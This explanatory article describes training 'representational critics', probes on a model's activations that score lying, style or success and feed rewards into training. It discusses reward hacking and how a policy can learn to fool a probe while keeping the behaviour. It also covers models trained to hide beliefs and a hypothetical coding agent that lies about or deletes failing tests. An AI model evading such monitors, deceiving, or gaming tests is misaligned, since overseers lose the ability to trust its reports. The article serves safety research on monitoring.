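# Representational critics in AI training: learned monitors that score a model's internal states

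## What a representational critic is

A representational critic is a learned system that scores a language model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Developers then use the scores in training. Other graders score the text a model produces. They are used in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers score its responses and adjust it towards those that score well. These scores may come from people, from a program that checks the answer, or from a second model.

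### A critic of three numbers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers. These are the model's activations, or internal states. Real lists run to thousands of entries, but suppose this one has three: h = (0.8, −1.2, 2.0), recorded at one layer on the last token of an answer. A critic of lying needs a weight for each entry, say w = (1.5, −0.5, 0.4), and a bias, b = −1.0. It multiplies and adds:

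w·h + b = 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.8 − 1.0 = 1.6

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(1.6) is about 0.83. The critic score for this answer is therefore an 83% probability of a lie.

To find the weights, researchers collect answers labeled as lies or honest, run the language model over them, record its activations, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels. The language model doesn't change. A small classifier or regressor trained this way is called a probe, and one that only takes a weighted sum of the activations is called a linear probe.

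The probe becomes a critic when developers use its score in training. Suppose they give 1 point for solving the task and subtract half the critic score. If the answer solved the task and has a critic score of 0.83, it earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.83, or 0.585. An equally correct answer with a critic score of 0.10 earns 0.95, so training will favour it.

Three measures describe how well the critic performs. The AUC is the probability that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The other two depend on a cut-off score above which the critic flags an answer. The true-positive rate is the share of lies it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers it flags. Lowering the cut-off tends to catch more lies but also flag more honest answers, and it does not change the AUC.

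### How a score changes a model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines it as a probability distribution over possible completions of a prompt. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training, and the reward is the numerical score it receives. Training makes high-reward rollouts more likely. Because the reward is only a proxy for what the developers want, a policy can also get a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which is called reward hacking.

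A common way to limit this is the KL penalty. It compares the probabilities that the policy and a fixed reference model assign to the policy's own text, and penalizes the difference. The reference model is usually the policy as it was before this stage of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, and notes that some recent training recipes omit it. The penalty acts on output probabilities, so it does not directly constrain the activations.

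Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of two training methods that recur in work on critics. It samples several rollouts for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward, and in its standard form divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Suppose a group contains the two correct answers from the example and two wrong ones, which receive no task reward and have critic scores of 0.10, so that each has a total reward of −0.05. The average of the four rewards is 0.36. The unsuspicious correct answer is 0.59 above the average, and the wrong ones are 0.41 below it. The probable lie is still 0.23 above the average, so GRPO reinforces it too, but less strongly. In this group, the developers would have to weight the critic at about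 0.9 rather than 0.5 before training made the probable lie less likely.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no fresh rollouts. It learns from fixed pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For each response it measures how far the policy has raised the log-probability relative to the reference model. Writing those two changes as Δ(chosen) and Δ(rejected), the loss for a pair is

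−log σ(β[Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)])

The DPO loss falls as the policy moves towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, and β sets how strongly DPO ties the policy to the reference model. In DPO, a critic fits most naturally before training, when it can help decide which response in each pair is the chosen one. In GRPO, the critic scores new rollouts at every step, so the policy has many more chances to produce rollouts that the critic scores wrongly.

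### The definition and its neighbours

A critic is defined by what it reads, what it predicts, and what its score is used for. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents POISE, a training algorithm whose critic is a linear probe. The probe reads the policy's hidden states, averaged over the last tokens of the prompt and of the reasoning, along with measures of the policy's uncertainty about the tokens it produced. It predicts the reward the policy can expect on that prompt, and the algorithm subtracts this prediction from the reward each rollout earned.

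The property a critic predicts can be as simple as writing style. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes probes for five writing styles, for use inside the training loop. It also uses vectors and banks of features in training, but these are critics only where they return a score. A probe used only to observe a finished model is a monitor, not a critic.

| System | What it takes in | What it returns |
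|---|---|---|
| Output judge | The text of the response | A grade |
| Monitor of written reasoning | The reasoning that a model writes out before its answer | A verdict on that reasoning |
| Value head in actor-critic learning | Hidden states at each token, often in a separate copy of the model | The reward to expect from that point on |
| Ordinary reward model | Its own last hidden state, after processing prompt and response | A quality score |
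| Representational critic | Activations of the policy, or of a frozen copy of it | The probability or amount of a chosen property |

An ordinary reward model resembles a representational critic but usually differs in what it reads and how it is trained. In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, a small linear head turns a language model's hidden state at the last token into a single number. The head is mechanically a linear probe. But the reward model is normally a separate network that receives only the policy's text, and developers commonly train this network along with the head, so its hidden states change to fit the preference labels. A representational critic reads states that already exist, and only its readout is fitted to the labels.

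Some systems fall between representational critics and judges. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a judge model frozen, fits a linear probe to its last-token state, and uses the probe's probabilities as the reward. The system is built like a critic but falls just outside the definition, because the states it scores carry information about how the judge, rather than the model being trained, processes the text.

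The word "critic" comes from actor-critic learning, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates the reward still to come. In PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, the critic is typically a second network about as large as the policy, which Choi and colleagues say roughly doubles the memory and computation needed for optimisation. GRPO avoids the second network by averaging rewards over a group of rollouts, but an accurate average takes many rollouts of the same prompt, so each batch can include fewer prompts. POISE estimates the reward from states that the policy has already computed. In tests on four models, the largest of them GPT-OSS-120B, its probe was competitive with a separate policy-sized critic and often more accurate. The comparison favoured the probe somewhat, because it also had information from the rollout that the separate critic lacked.

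The same kind of probe can supply a value estimate or a reward, but the two affect training differently. A value estimate predicts the expected reward. Subtracting it from the actual reward makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction, provided that the estimate does not depend on the rollout being scored. Choi and colleagues ensure this by sampling two independent rollouts per prompt and estimating each one's value from the other's states. Including a lie score in the reward, by contrast, changes the goal of training.

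"Representational critic" is not a standard term, and work on the idea goes by many names. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, write of feature rewards, and Choi and colleagues of value estimation from internal states. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) uses the term intrinsic rewards. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) groups several related methods as reward modelling from internal representations. Others write of probes as rewards or of interpretability-in-the-loop training, where interpretability is the study of what networks compute internally. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses a broader term, "intentional design", in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It covers any attempt to steer what a model learns with interpretability tools, including methods that act on the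 training update directly and never produce a score.

### Reasons for reading inside

One reason to score a model's internal states is that they may represent something its output does not show. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports that a linear readout of a language-model agent's hidden states can rank the available actions correctly even when the agent takes the worse one. In some of those cases, a simple count of distance to the goal ranks the actions wrongly while the readout ranks them correctly, which suggests that the readout relies on more than that distance. For mathematics, *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* averaged the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each solution and separated right solutions from wrong ones with about 80% accuracy at every layer. How impressive that accuracy is depends on how often the model's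 solutions were right.

A more direct test compares a probe with the same model's written grades. When Prasad and colleagues used probes to choose among 256 attempted corrections of a false claim, the choices were nearly 15 percentage points better than when the model graded the attempts in words. Some of that gap may exist because the probes were trained on a stronger grader's labels, while the model had only a prompt.

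*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, surveys comparisons between probes and text-based monitors and finds mixed results. Probes did as well or better at predicting from written reasoning whether a response would be safe, and at detecting strategic dishonesty. However, access to internals did not help an automated auditing agent, and probes were ineffective in one test on a model with a hidden goal. A probe can also detect something related to its target instead of the target itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that one family of deception probes detected when a model was operating under deceptive instructions, even if its output was correct, but could not distinguish successful deception from failed deception. Used as a critic, such a probe would penalise the model for the instructions it was given and might provide little training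 signal about deception itself.

A simpler reason to use a representational critic is cost. When the critic reads the policy's own states, the policy has already done most of the computation, and the critic only has to compute a weighted sum. A critic that reads a frozen copy also requires running that copy over the text, but this can still cost far less than using a strong grader. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of their probes at about one ninetieth of that of the grader that supplied the labels. Labels also cost money, but a small probe may not need many. The reward probe in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used 3,766 labels, which cost about $2.43 in total.

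An assistant may agree with a user because the user's claim is true, or because training has made it agree with almost anything, and its reply can be the same in both cases. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) calls the general problem textual reward aliasing, in which different internal processes produce indistinguishable text and so receive identical rewards. Its remedy is a reward model of about 46 million parameters that takes in hidden states and attention maps (records of which earlier tokens the network drew on). This raised pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, by an average of 2.88%. This modest improvement does not by itself establish that the new reward distinguished good causes from bad ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that internal detectors have an advantage when the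 output looks safe but the activations reveal strategic deception, and that their robustness varies from one setting to another.

### Whose activations

How much a critic can reveal about the causes of a policy's behavior depends on which model's activations it reads. In the strict sense, a representational critic reads the policy's own current activations, as the probe in POISE does. In a looser sense, it reads the activations of a frozen copy, which processes the policy's text but does not change as the policy learns. Prasad and colleagues use a frozen copy to compute their training rewards.

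A network with fixed weights produces the same activations from the same tokens, apart from rounding, so a score computed from a frozen copy's activations depends only on the text. The score may reflect knowledge that the copy would not express in its output, but if two policies write the same response to the same prompt, both get the same score even if their internal computations differ. A score computed from the policy's own activations also depends on the policy's weights, so it can change when the policy arrives at the same response in a different way.

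Because of that sensitivity, training can lower the score by changing the activations without changing the behaviour. Goodfire acknowledges that when naive methods send the training signal back through a probe, the model learns to fool the probe and keeps the behaviour. A frozen copy prevents this because updates to the policy do not directly alter the copy's states, so the policy can improve its score only by writing different text. It could still learn to write text that receives the wrong score.

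A frozen copy also differs from a frozen critic, whose own weights stay fixed while the policy trains, whichever states it reads. Choi and colleagues use neither, and refit their probe on recent rollouts at every training step so that it keeps up with the policy's changing states.

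## Choosing what the critic judges and obtaining labels

A critic's labels determine what it learns to detect, whichever model's activations it reads. Developers therefore have to decide what the labels should record and then find someone or something that can supply them.

### Facts, causes and forecasts

Suppose a coding agent reports "all tests pass" after working on a bug. A critic could judge whether that sentence is false. This is a fact about the text, and running the tests gives the correct label. For a claim about history or medicine, a person or a model with good reference works could supply the label. The label is the same whichever model wrote the sentence, so a critic that judges factual accuracy can read a frozen copy of the policy without missing anything the label depends on.

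A critic could instead judge the cause of the behaviour. The agent may have seen a test fail and lied about it, misread the log, or taken the shortcut of deleting the failing tests, which makes its report true but worthless. A correct label would identify the process inside the model that produced the report, which nobody can observe directly. Experimenters are best placed to supply such labels when they created the cause themselves, for instance by instructing a model to lie, or when they rerun the model under changed conditions to find out what its behaviour depends on.

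A forecast estimates, partway through an attempt, how likely the attempt is to succeed. The label is the outcome, which a test can supply once the attempt is over. Each outcome is only a success or a failure, but a probe trained on many of them learns to approximate the fraction of continuations from a given point that succeed. If seven in ten succeed, the correct forecast is about 0.7. The probe in POISE makes forecasts of this kind.

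A critic that forecasts whether the policy will succeed may gain little from reading the policy's own states rather than another model's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last token of a question, before the model had answered, to predict whether its answer would be right. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing probes on the model's own states with probes on another model's states. Over the full test sets, probes on the other model's states usually did about as well, partly because the models succeeded or failed together on 75 to 80% of questions. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for factual knowledge and none for mathematics. A critic that forecasts success in mathematics from the question alone may therefore mostly measure how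 hard the question is.

### Where labels come from

One source of labels is an expensive grader whose judgments a probe is trained to predict. Prasad and colleagues label false claims this way. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies the method to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. GPT-4o graded 500 answers to science questions with a yes or no for each criterion, producing 3,766 labels at a cost of about $2.43. The paper trains a single linear probe on 450 of the answers and uses the other 50 to choose its settings. The probe reads the internal states of a frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, whose prompt includes the criterion, so the same probe can handle every criterion. The policy is a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

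If p_j is the probe's probability that an answer meets criterion j, and w_j is the importance of that criterion, the reward is

R = Σ w_j p_j / Σ w_j

An answer with probabilities of 0.9 on a criterion of weight 3 and 0.4 on a criterion of weight 1 would earn (2.7 + 0.4)/4, or 0.775.

Training on this reward raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with a larger judge, Qwen3-8B, which wrote out its verdicts, raised the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time. The test had only 100 prompts and the confidence intervals overlap, so the result is better evidence of equal quality with less judging time than of a clearly higher score. More labels would have helped little. In a separate test on fixed answers, increasing the number of training questions from 100 to 1,000 raised the probe's agreement with GPT-4o from 0.805 to 0.834, measured by macro-F1, which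 gives met and unmet criteria equal weight.

Closer agreement with the labels did not guarantee a better reward. Probes on 4B and 8B judges matched GPT-4o slightly more closely on fixed answers, but policies trained on their rewards scored only 0.588 and 0.506. The 8B probe gave nearly every rollout in the sampled groups the same high reward, so GRPO had little difference in reward to learn from.

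A probe of this kind learns to reproduce its grader's judgments, including the mistaken ones. In an audit on a companion set of general prompts, a human agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criterion decisions, weighted by importance. Most of the disagreements concerned more subjective qualities such as completeness and clarity. GPT-4o also graded the finished policy, so a bias shared by the probe and GPT-4o could have inflated the measured gain. A blind comparison somewhat eases this concern, since members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer on 72 of 100 prompts and the original model's on 6.

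Cheaper substitutes for a grader can reduce accuracy. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared automatic ways of marking answers as correct and found that labels from a language-model judge gave the best probe results. It warns against measures that only compare wording, since a correct answer can use different words from the reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found human preference data too weak a signal to be useful. It labels strong models' responses as good and weaker models' as bad, without using a grader. This provides labels in bulk, but a probe could predict the labels by recognising the strong models' style.

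For an abstract concept, developers can write contrastive pairs, sentences that match except in that concept. "The clerk reported the true total" and "the clerk reported a false total" are one such pair. Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's removes much of what they share, such as the clerk and the grammar. Averaging the differences over many pairs gives a direction that can serve as the weights of a linear probe:

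w = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

Here h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the activations for the two members of pair i. Labeling takes almost no work because the writer knows which sentence contains the concept. But the labels describe the sentence, and a model reading about a false total is not reporting one, so the probe may detect the topic of dishonesty rather than dishonesty by the model. Pairs about shortcuts have the same weakness.

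Paired honest and dishonest answers are closer to a model's actual conduct, because the model produces them itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built such a set from trivia questions. The model answered each question once under a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encouraged honesty and once under one that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth. The evaluation set has about 5,000 answers and uses 64 prompts of each type, with motives that range from pressure to role-play. This variety makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising one particular instruction. However, every lie in the set follows a prompt that encouraged lying.

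Automatic checkers, such as unit tests or a comparison with a known numerical answer, are the cheapest source of labels at scale and work well for critics that forecast whether an attempt will pass. They record whether an attempt passed, but not how. An agent that deletes the failing tests gets the same label as one that repairs the code, so a critic meant to detect shortcuts needs labels from another source.

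### The reporter problem

Even when every human label is correct, a critic trained on those labels may learn what the labeller would conclude instead of what the model represents. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) and made it the centre of its research.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief tampers with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast what the camera will show. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on episodes simple enough for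 them to judge with confidence.

This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and seeing the actions.

| Episode | Diamond | Camera picture | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a quiet night | In place | Diamond on its pedestal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
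| Training: a thief walks out with it | Gone | Empty pedestal | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Training: a thief tapes a crude photograph over the lens | Gone | An obvious photograph | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Later: a thief feeds the camera a flawless fake | Gone | Diamond on its pedestal | Safe (wrong) | Stolen | Safe |

Both reporters, the simulator and the direct translator, answer every training item correctly, so training on the labels doesn't favour the translator. A labelling mistake would favour the simulator, because the simulator would reproduce the mistake and training would penalise the translator for its correct answer.

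Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is optimal for the training objective in all circumstances simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that favors none of the equally capable agents may still produce one that simulates the evaluator. In their example, a model learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels. It may learn to predict whether code works or whether the engineer would approve it, and these predictions differ when the code contains bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

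The theorems concern methods that select an agent by its behaviour alone. A critic reads activations, so it has more information, but its labels still come from the evaluator. A linear probe is too simple to reproduce a person's reasoning, so it could act as a human simulator only if the activations already contained what the person would conclude. A language model trained to predict human writing may well represent those conclusions, and then the labels alone would not determine whether the probe picks up the person's conclusion or the property it is meant to detect.

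One remedy is to collect labels from people who know more than an observer would. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter that simulated a more careful human, one who checked for every trick a person could devise, would match the labels and still miss a trick beyond human understanding. AI assistants could help the labellers understand more, though training a model to predict well may take far less work than explaining to people everything it has learned.

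Other remedies change the training objective so that it favours the translator. The Alignment Research Center held a contest for such ideas and received 197 proposals, which its *ELK prize results* groups by the counterexamples that defeat them. One group of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the camera picture stays the same. A simulator can also earn this reward by using the internal state to pick at random among the explanations a person would find possible. Another group penalises reporters for using too many of the predictor's activations, but predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true.

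ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible, not likely. Experiments give a better idea of how the remedies do in practice. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that train on easy questions in the hope of truthful answers to hard ones, and methods that use no outside labels. They built datasets where some other feature stood out more than truth, true and false items were out of balance, or some questions had no well-defined answer. No method performed reliably on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

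*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training the model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. At deployment, developers ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. No training item comes from an ideal evaluator, so the method depends on the model extrapolating correctly.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also hoped to avoid needing labels for tampering by detecting when a good-looking result arises from an unusual internal mechanism. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has formalized this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

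There may also be cases that no choice of labels could solve. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers, which picks a random number a and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, but a few other numbers, such as 561, also pass for every a, so this test alone cannot tell them from primes. If a predictor represented real safety and successful tampering in a similarly entangled way, no efficient critic could separate them, however good its labels. Better primality tests exist, and the essay gives no proven example of two mechanisms that cannot be told apart. Its author still sees only about a 20% chance of a general guarantee strong enough to rule out tampering.

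### Telling a lie from a mistake

Labels for intent are hard to assign because a false answer can be either a lie or a mistake. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The answer is a lie if the model represents Canberra as the capital and names Sydney to mislead the user, but a mistake if it has learned the wrong capital. To label lies, developers therefore also need to measure what the model represented as true when it answered. Otherwise, they may train a critic that penalises honest mistakes.

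The simplest such measurement is to ask the model the same question in a neutral setting. Developers can also ask it for a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many responses and checked how much a single stated probability revealed about them. For the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the inferred belief, but it was much less informative for weak models. Neither method is reliable when a model has a reason to maintain a lie.

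A belief measured in one setting may also not hold in another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Google's Gemini a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini rarely dropped the claim under ordinary questioning, but it did not persist in this way when instructed to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the system prompt stating it was Qwen probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a dataset that labelled these answers as lies because Gemini normally gives its real name would be wrong.

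Role-play also makes labels ambiguous. In one honesty test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also wrote stage directions for its own posture and expression, as one would in fiction. Writing a character who lies deceives nobody, so the denial may not count as deception. Smith and colleagues also distinguish strategic deception from conditioned responses. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes. To tell the two apart, researchers can change the circumstances and watch the behaviour. A strategic liar should adjust when its listener already knows the truth, while a conditioned response would probably stay the same.

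Training a model to lie does not guarantee a correct label either. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. When asked to translate a sentence into French, one of these models reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine word endings. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. The label is well supported in this case only because the model wrote its belief down. On these 13 models, detectors that read activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) between 0.50 and 0.65, much worse than on prompted lies. A judge that read the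 reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the selection favoured models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Labels taken from written reasoning create another problem for a critic. Deception that a model never spells out gets labeled "honest", so a probe can score well by detecting explicit talk of deceiving someone. Smith and colleagues consider an easier target: whether the model knowingly states a falsehood, whatever its aims. Labelers then don't have to prove a motive, but they still need to know what the model believes.

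Labellers need a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs its grader that a false statement is not automatically deceptive, that a true statement can be deceptive if it was chosen to mislead, and that a case with a plausible innocent explanation gets the label "none". This rule protects against false accusations, but if developers then use "none" as the honest class, they teach the critic to treat well-disguised lies as honest. Developers can avoid this by leaving unclear cases out of the training set, though the critic's scores on such cases then depend entirely on how it generalises from the clear ones.

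## Designing the reader: layers, tokens and architecture

Once developers have labels, they still need a reader, a function that turns a response's activations into a score. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, computes 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers, so a 400-token answer produces about 52 million of them. Most readers use one layer and some of the tokens, and combine the numbers with a short formula.

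### Which layer

Layers near the input mostly represent individual words and layers near the output prepare the next token, so developers usually start with the middle layers. To choose more exactly, they fit a lightweight probe at every layer and compare the probes on held-out examples. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) did this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used five-fold cross-validation on the training examples and chose the earliest layer with the highest AUC.

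The best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and 20 for high stakes (conversations where a mistake could do serious harm). Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex properties emerge in later layers. Their deceptive examples differ from the honest ones by only one instruction, whereas recognising sycophancy means comparing the reply with the truth of the user's claim.

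Validation scores can be too similar across layers to show which one is best. For deception, the AUC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. But on role-play dialogues that differed more from the training examples, the best probe at layer 12 reached only 0.706, and the training data didn't show whether another layer would have done better. Developers can choose the layer using data closer to the critic's intended use, as long as they keep separate data for the final test.

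The layer where a property is easiest to read may also differ from the layer where it most influences the model. Adding the sycophancy or high-stakes direction to the activations changed the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript most at layers 6 to 10, well before the best layers for reading.

### Which tokens

A probe should ignore some tokens. In the deception data, the system prompt tells the assistant to be honest or deceptive, so a probe that read the prompt could succeed by detecting the word "deceptive". Bajwa and Poesio therefore used only tokens from the answer. For the high-stakes data, they dropped formatting tokens, which were identical in every example and made up 53% of a training example's tokens.

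The reader then has to reduce the remaining tokens to one score. Let x_j be the activations at token j of n, and let s_j = w·x_j + b be that token's score. The common choices are:

- last token: s_n
- mean: (1/n) Σ s_j
- maximum: max_j s_j
- attention: Σ a_j s_j, where a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ_k exp(q·x_k)

In the attention formula, q is a second learned vector that sets how much each token counts.

Suppose a 400-token answer contains one false claim, four tokens long. Each token of the claim scores +5 and every other token scores −3. The mean is (396 × (−3) + 4 × 5)/400, or −2.92, against −3 for an answer with no false claim. The logistic function turns these into 0.051 and 0.047, so the false claim barely changes the result. Now suppose that q·x_j is 6 for the tokens of the claim and 0 for the others. Each token of the claim then gets e⁶, or about 403, times the weight of an ordinary token.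 The four tokens together get 80% of the weight, so the score is 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × (−3) = 3.4, which the logistic function turns into 0.97.

| Way of combining tokens | 400 tokens, no false claim | 400 tokens, one false claim | 40,000 tokens, one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Attention | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Highest mean of ten neighbouring tokens | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
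| Maximum | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The last-token row assumes that the claim comes earlier and that the network has not carried any sign of it forward. Real networks often carry this information forward, so last-token readers can work. Attention fails on the very long answer because 39,996 ordinary tokens, each with a tiny weight, together outweigh the claim.

The maximum preserves a high token score however long the answer is, but it is prone to false alarms. If one ordinary token in 10,000 scored above 5 by accident, about 4% of honest 400-token answers and 98% of honest 40,000-token answers would contain such a token. Averaging scores over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum gives some protection, since a lone accidental +5 among tokens at −3 yields a mean of −2.2, or a probability of 0.10.

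Google DeepMind met the same trade-off when it built probes to detect cyberattack requests sent to its Gemini models (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The team trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts padded with code, some about a million tokens long. On these long prompts, a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of attacks and an attention probe missed 88%. Replacing the average in a trained attention probe with the maximum over tokens caught every attack but flagged 44% of harmless prompts. A probe that used the highest attention-weighted mean over any ten-token window missed 3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

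These probes monitored users' prompts, but the way token scores are combined would matter in training too. If the critic averaged them, a policy could shrink its penalty for a false claim by padding the answer. A critic that used the maximum score would favour short answers, because every extra token is another chance of a penalty.

The best choice also depends on where in the text the evidence is. Whether stakes are high depends on the whole situation, and Bajwa and Poesio's mean-pooled logistic probe detected high stakes in unfamiliar conversations with an AUC of 0.774, compared with 0.69 for last-token probes. Last-token probes were best at detecting sycophancy, with AUCs of up to 0.879, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word or two, and averaging diluted that difference. The attention probe came close to the best in both cases, so it is a reasonable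 default when developers don't know where the evidence is.

### Which function

The averaging method for contrastive pairs also works on unpaired examples. The weights are then the difference of means, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average activations of examples with and without the property. This method needs no optimisation and can work with few examples. But it gives weight to any entry whose average differs between the classes, even one that varies so much within each class that it is nearly useless. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe a variant that discounts noisy entries, w = C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where C is the covariance of the activations. Estimating C takes more data, however.

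Logistic regression looks for the weights that best predict the labels. With p_i = σ(w·x_i + b) and labels y_i of 0 or 1, it minimises

−Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

The last term penalises large weights. Logistic regression can use weak signals that a difference of means would miss, but it can also fit accidental regularities in the training set. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests, it was best at detecting deception and high stakes on unfamiliar data, but adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations changed the model's own judgement more. An accurate critic may therefore be reading a by-product of the property rather than the representation that drives behaviour.

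Both methods produce a weighted sum, and there are properties that no weighted sum can detect. Let B be 1 if the model represents a claim as true and 0 if it represents it as false, and let A be 1 if its answer affirms the claim and 0 if it denies it. The answer is a lie when A and B differ. A linear reader computes w_A·A + w_B·B + c, which would have to be positive for both kinds of lie and negative for both kinds of honest answer. But the scores of the two lies add up to w_A + w_B + 2c, and so do the scores of the two honest answers. That total would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works.

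A small neural network of the form v·ReLU(Wx + c) + b, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, can separate lies from honest answers. Here ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A) is 1 for every lie and 0 for every honest answer. A linear probe is enough if the language model already represents the mismatch between A and B as a direction of its own. To estimate how much signal linear probes miss, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* also trains a network with 256 hidden units. On activations with 4,096 entries, such a network has over a million weights, compared with 4,096 weights and a bias for a linear probe.

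A full attention probe may have several heads, each with its own q and weights, so different heads can respond to different kinds of evidence. The probe adds up their scores, but each head still takes a weighted average over tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also considers covariance pooling, which records information that averaging loses about how pairs of entries rise and fall together across the text.

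A probe can also read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, z, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Tyagi and Heimersheim keep the 1,024 features whose averages differ most between the classes and fit a linear probe, w·z, to those alone. Developers can then inspect which concepts contribute to a score, but the probe cannot detect anything the autoencoder failed to capture.

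### Why small readers need few labels

A reward model with billions of trainable weights can fit a limited set of labels in many ways that produce different scores on new text. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe has fewer ways to go wrong, because it can only combine features that the language model already learned in pretraining. The labels only have to locate the concept of a false claim among those features.

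Developers may have thousands of ordinary responses and only a handful of confirmed bad ones, so Tyagi and Heimersheim tested how few positive examples a probe needs. With 1 to 10 positives, adding all the available negatives beat a balanced training set by about 0.05 AUC for spam and for dishonesty. Using a language model to write variations on the positives helped about as much as doubling the number of positives. But ten or twenty variations per example made the probes worse, apparently because they fitted the language model's style. Larger models tended to need fewer positives. However, spam is an easy concept for a language model, and subtler misconduct might need many more positives.

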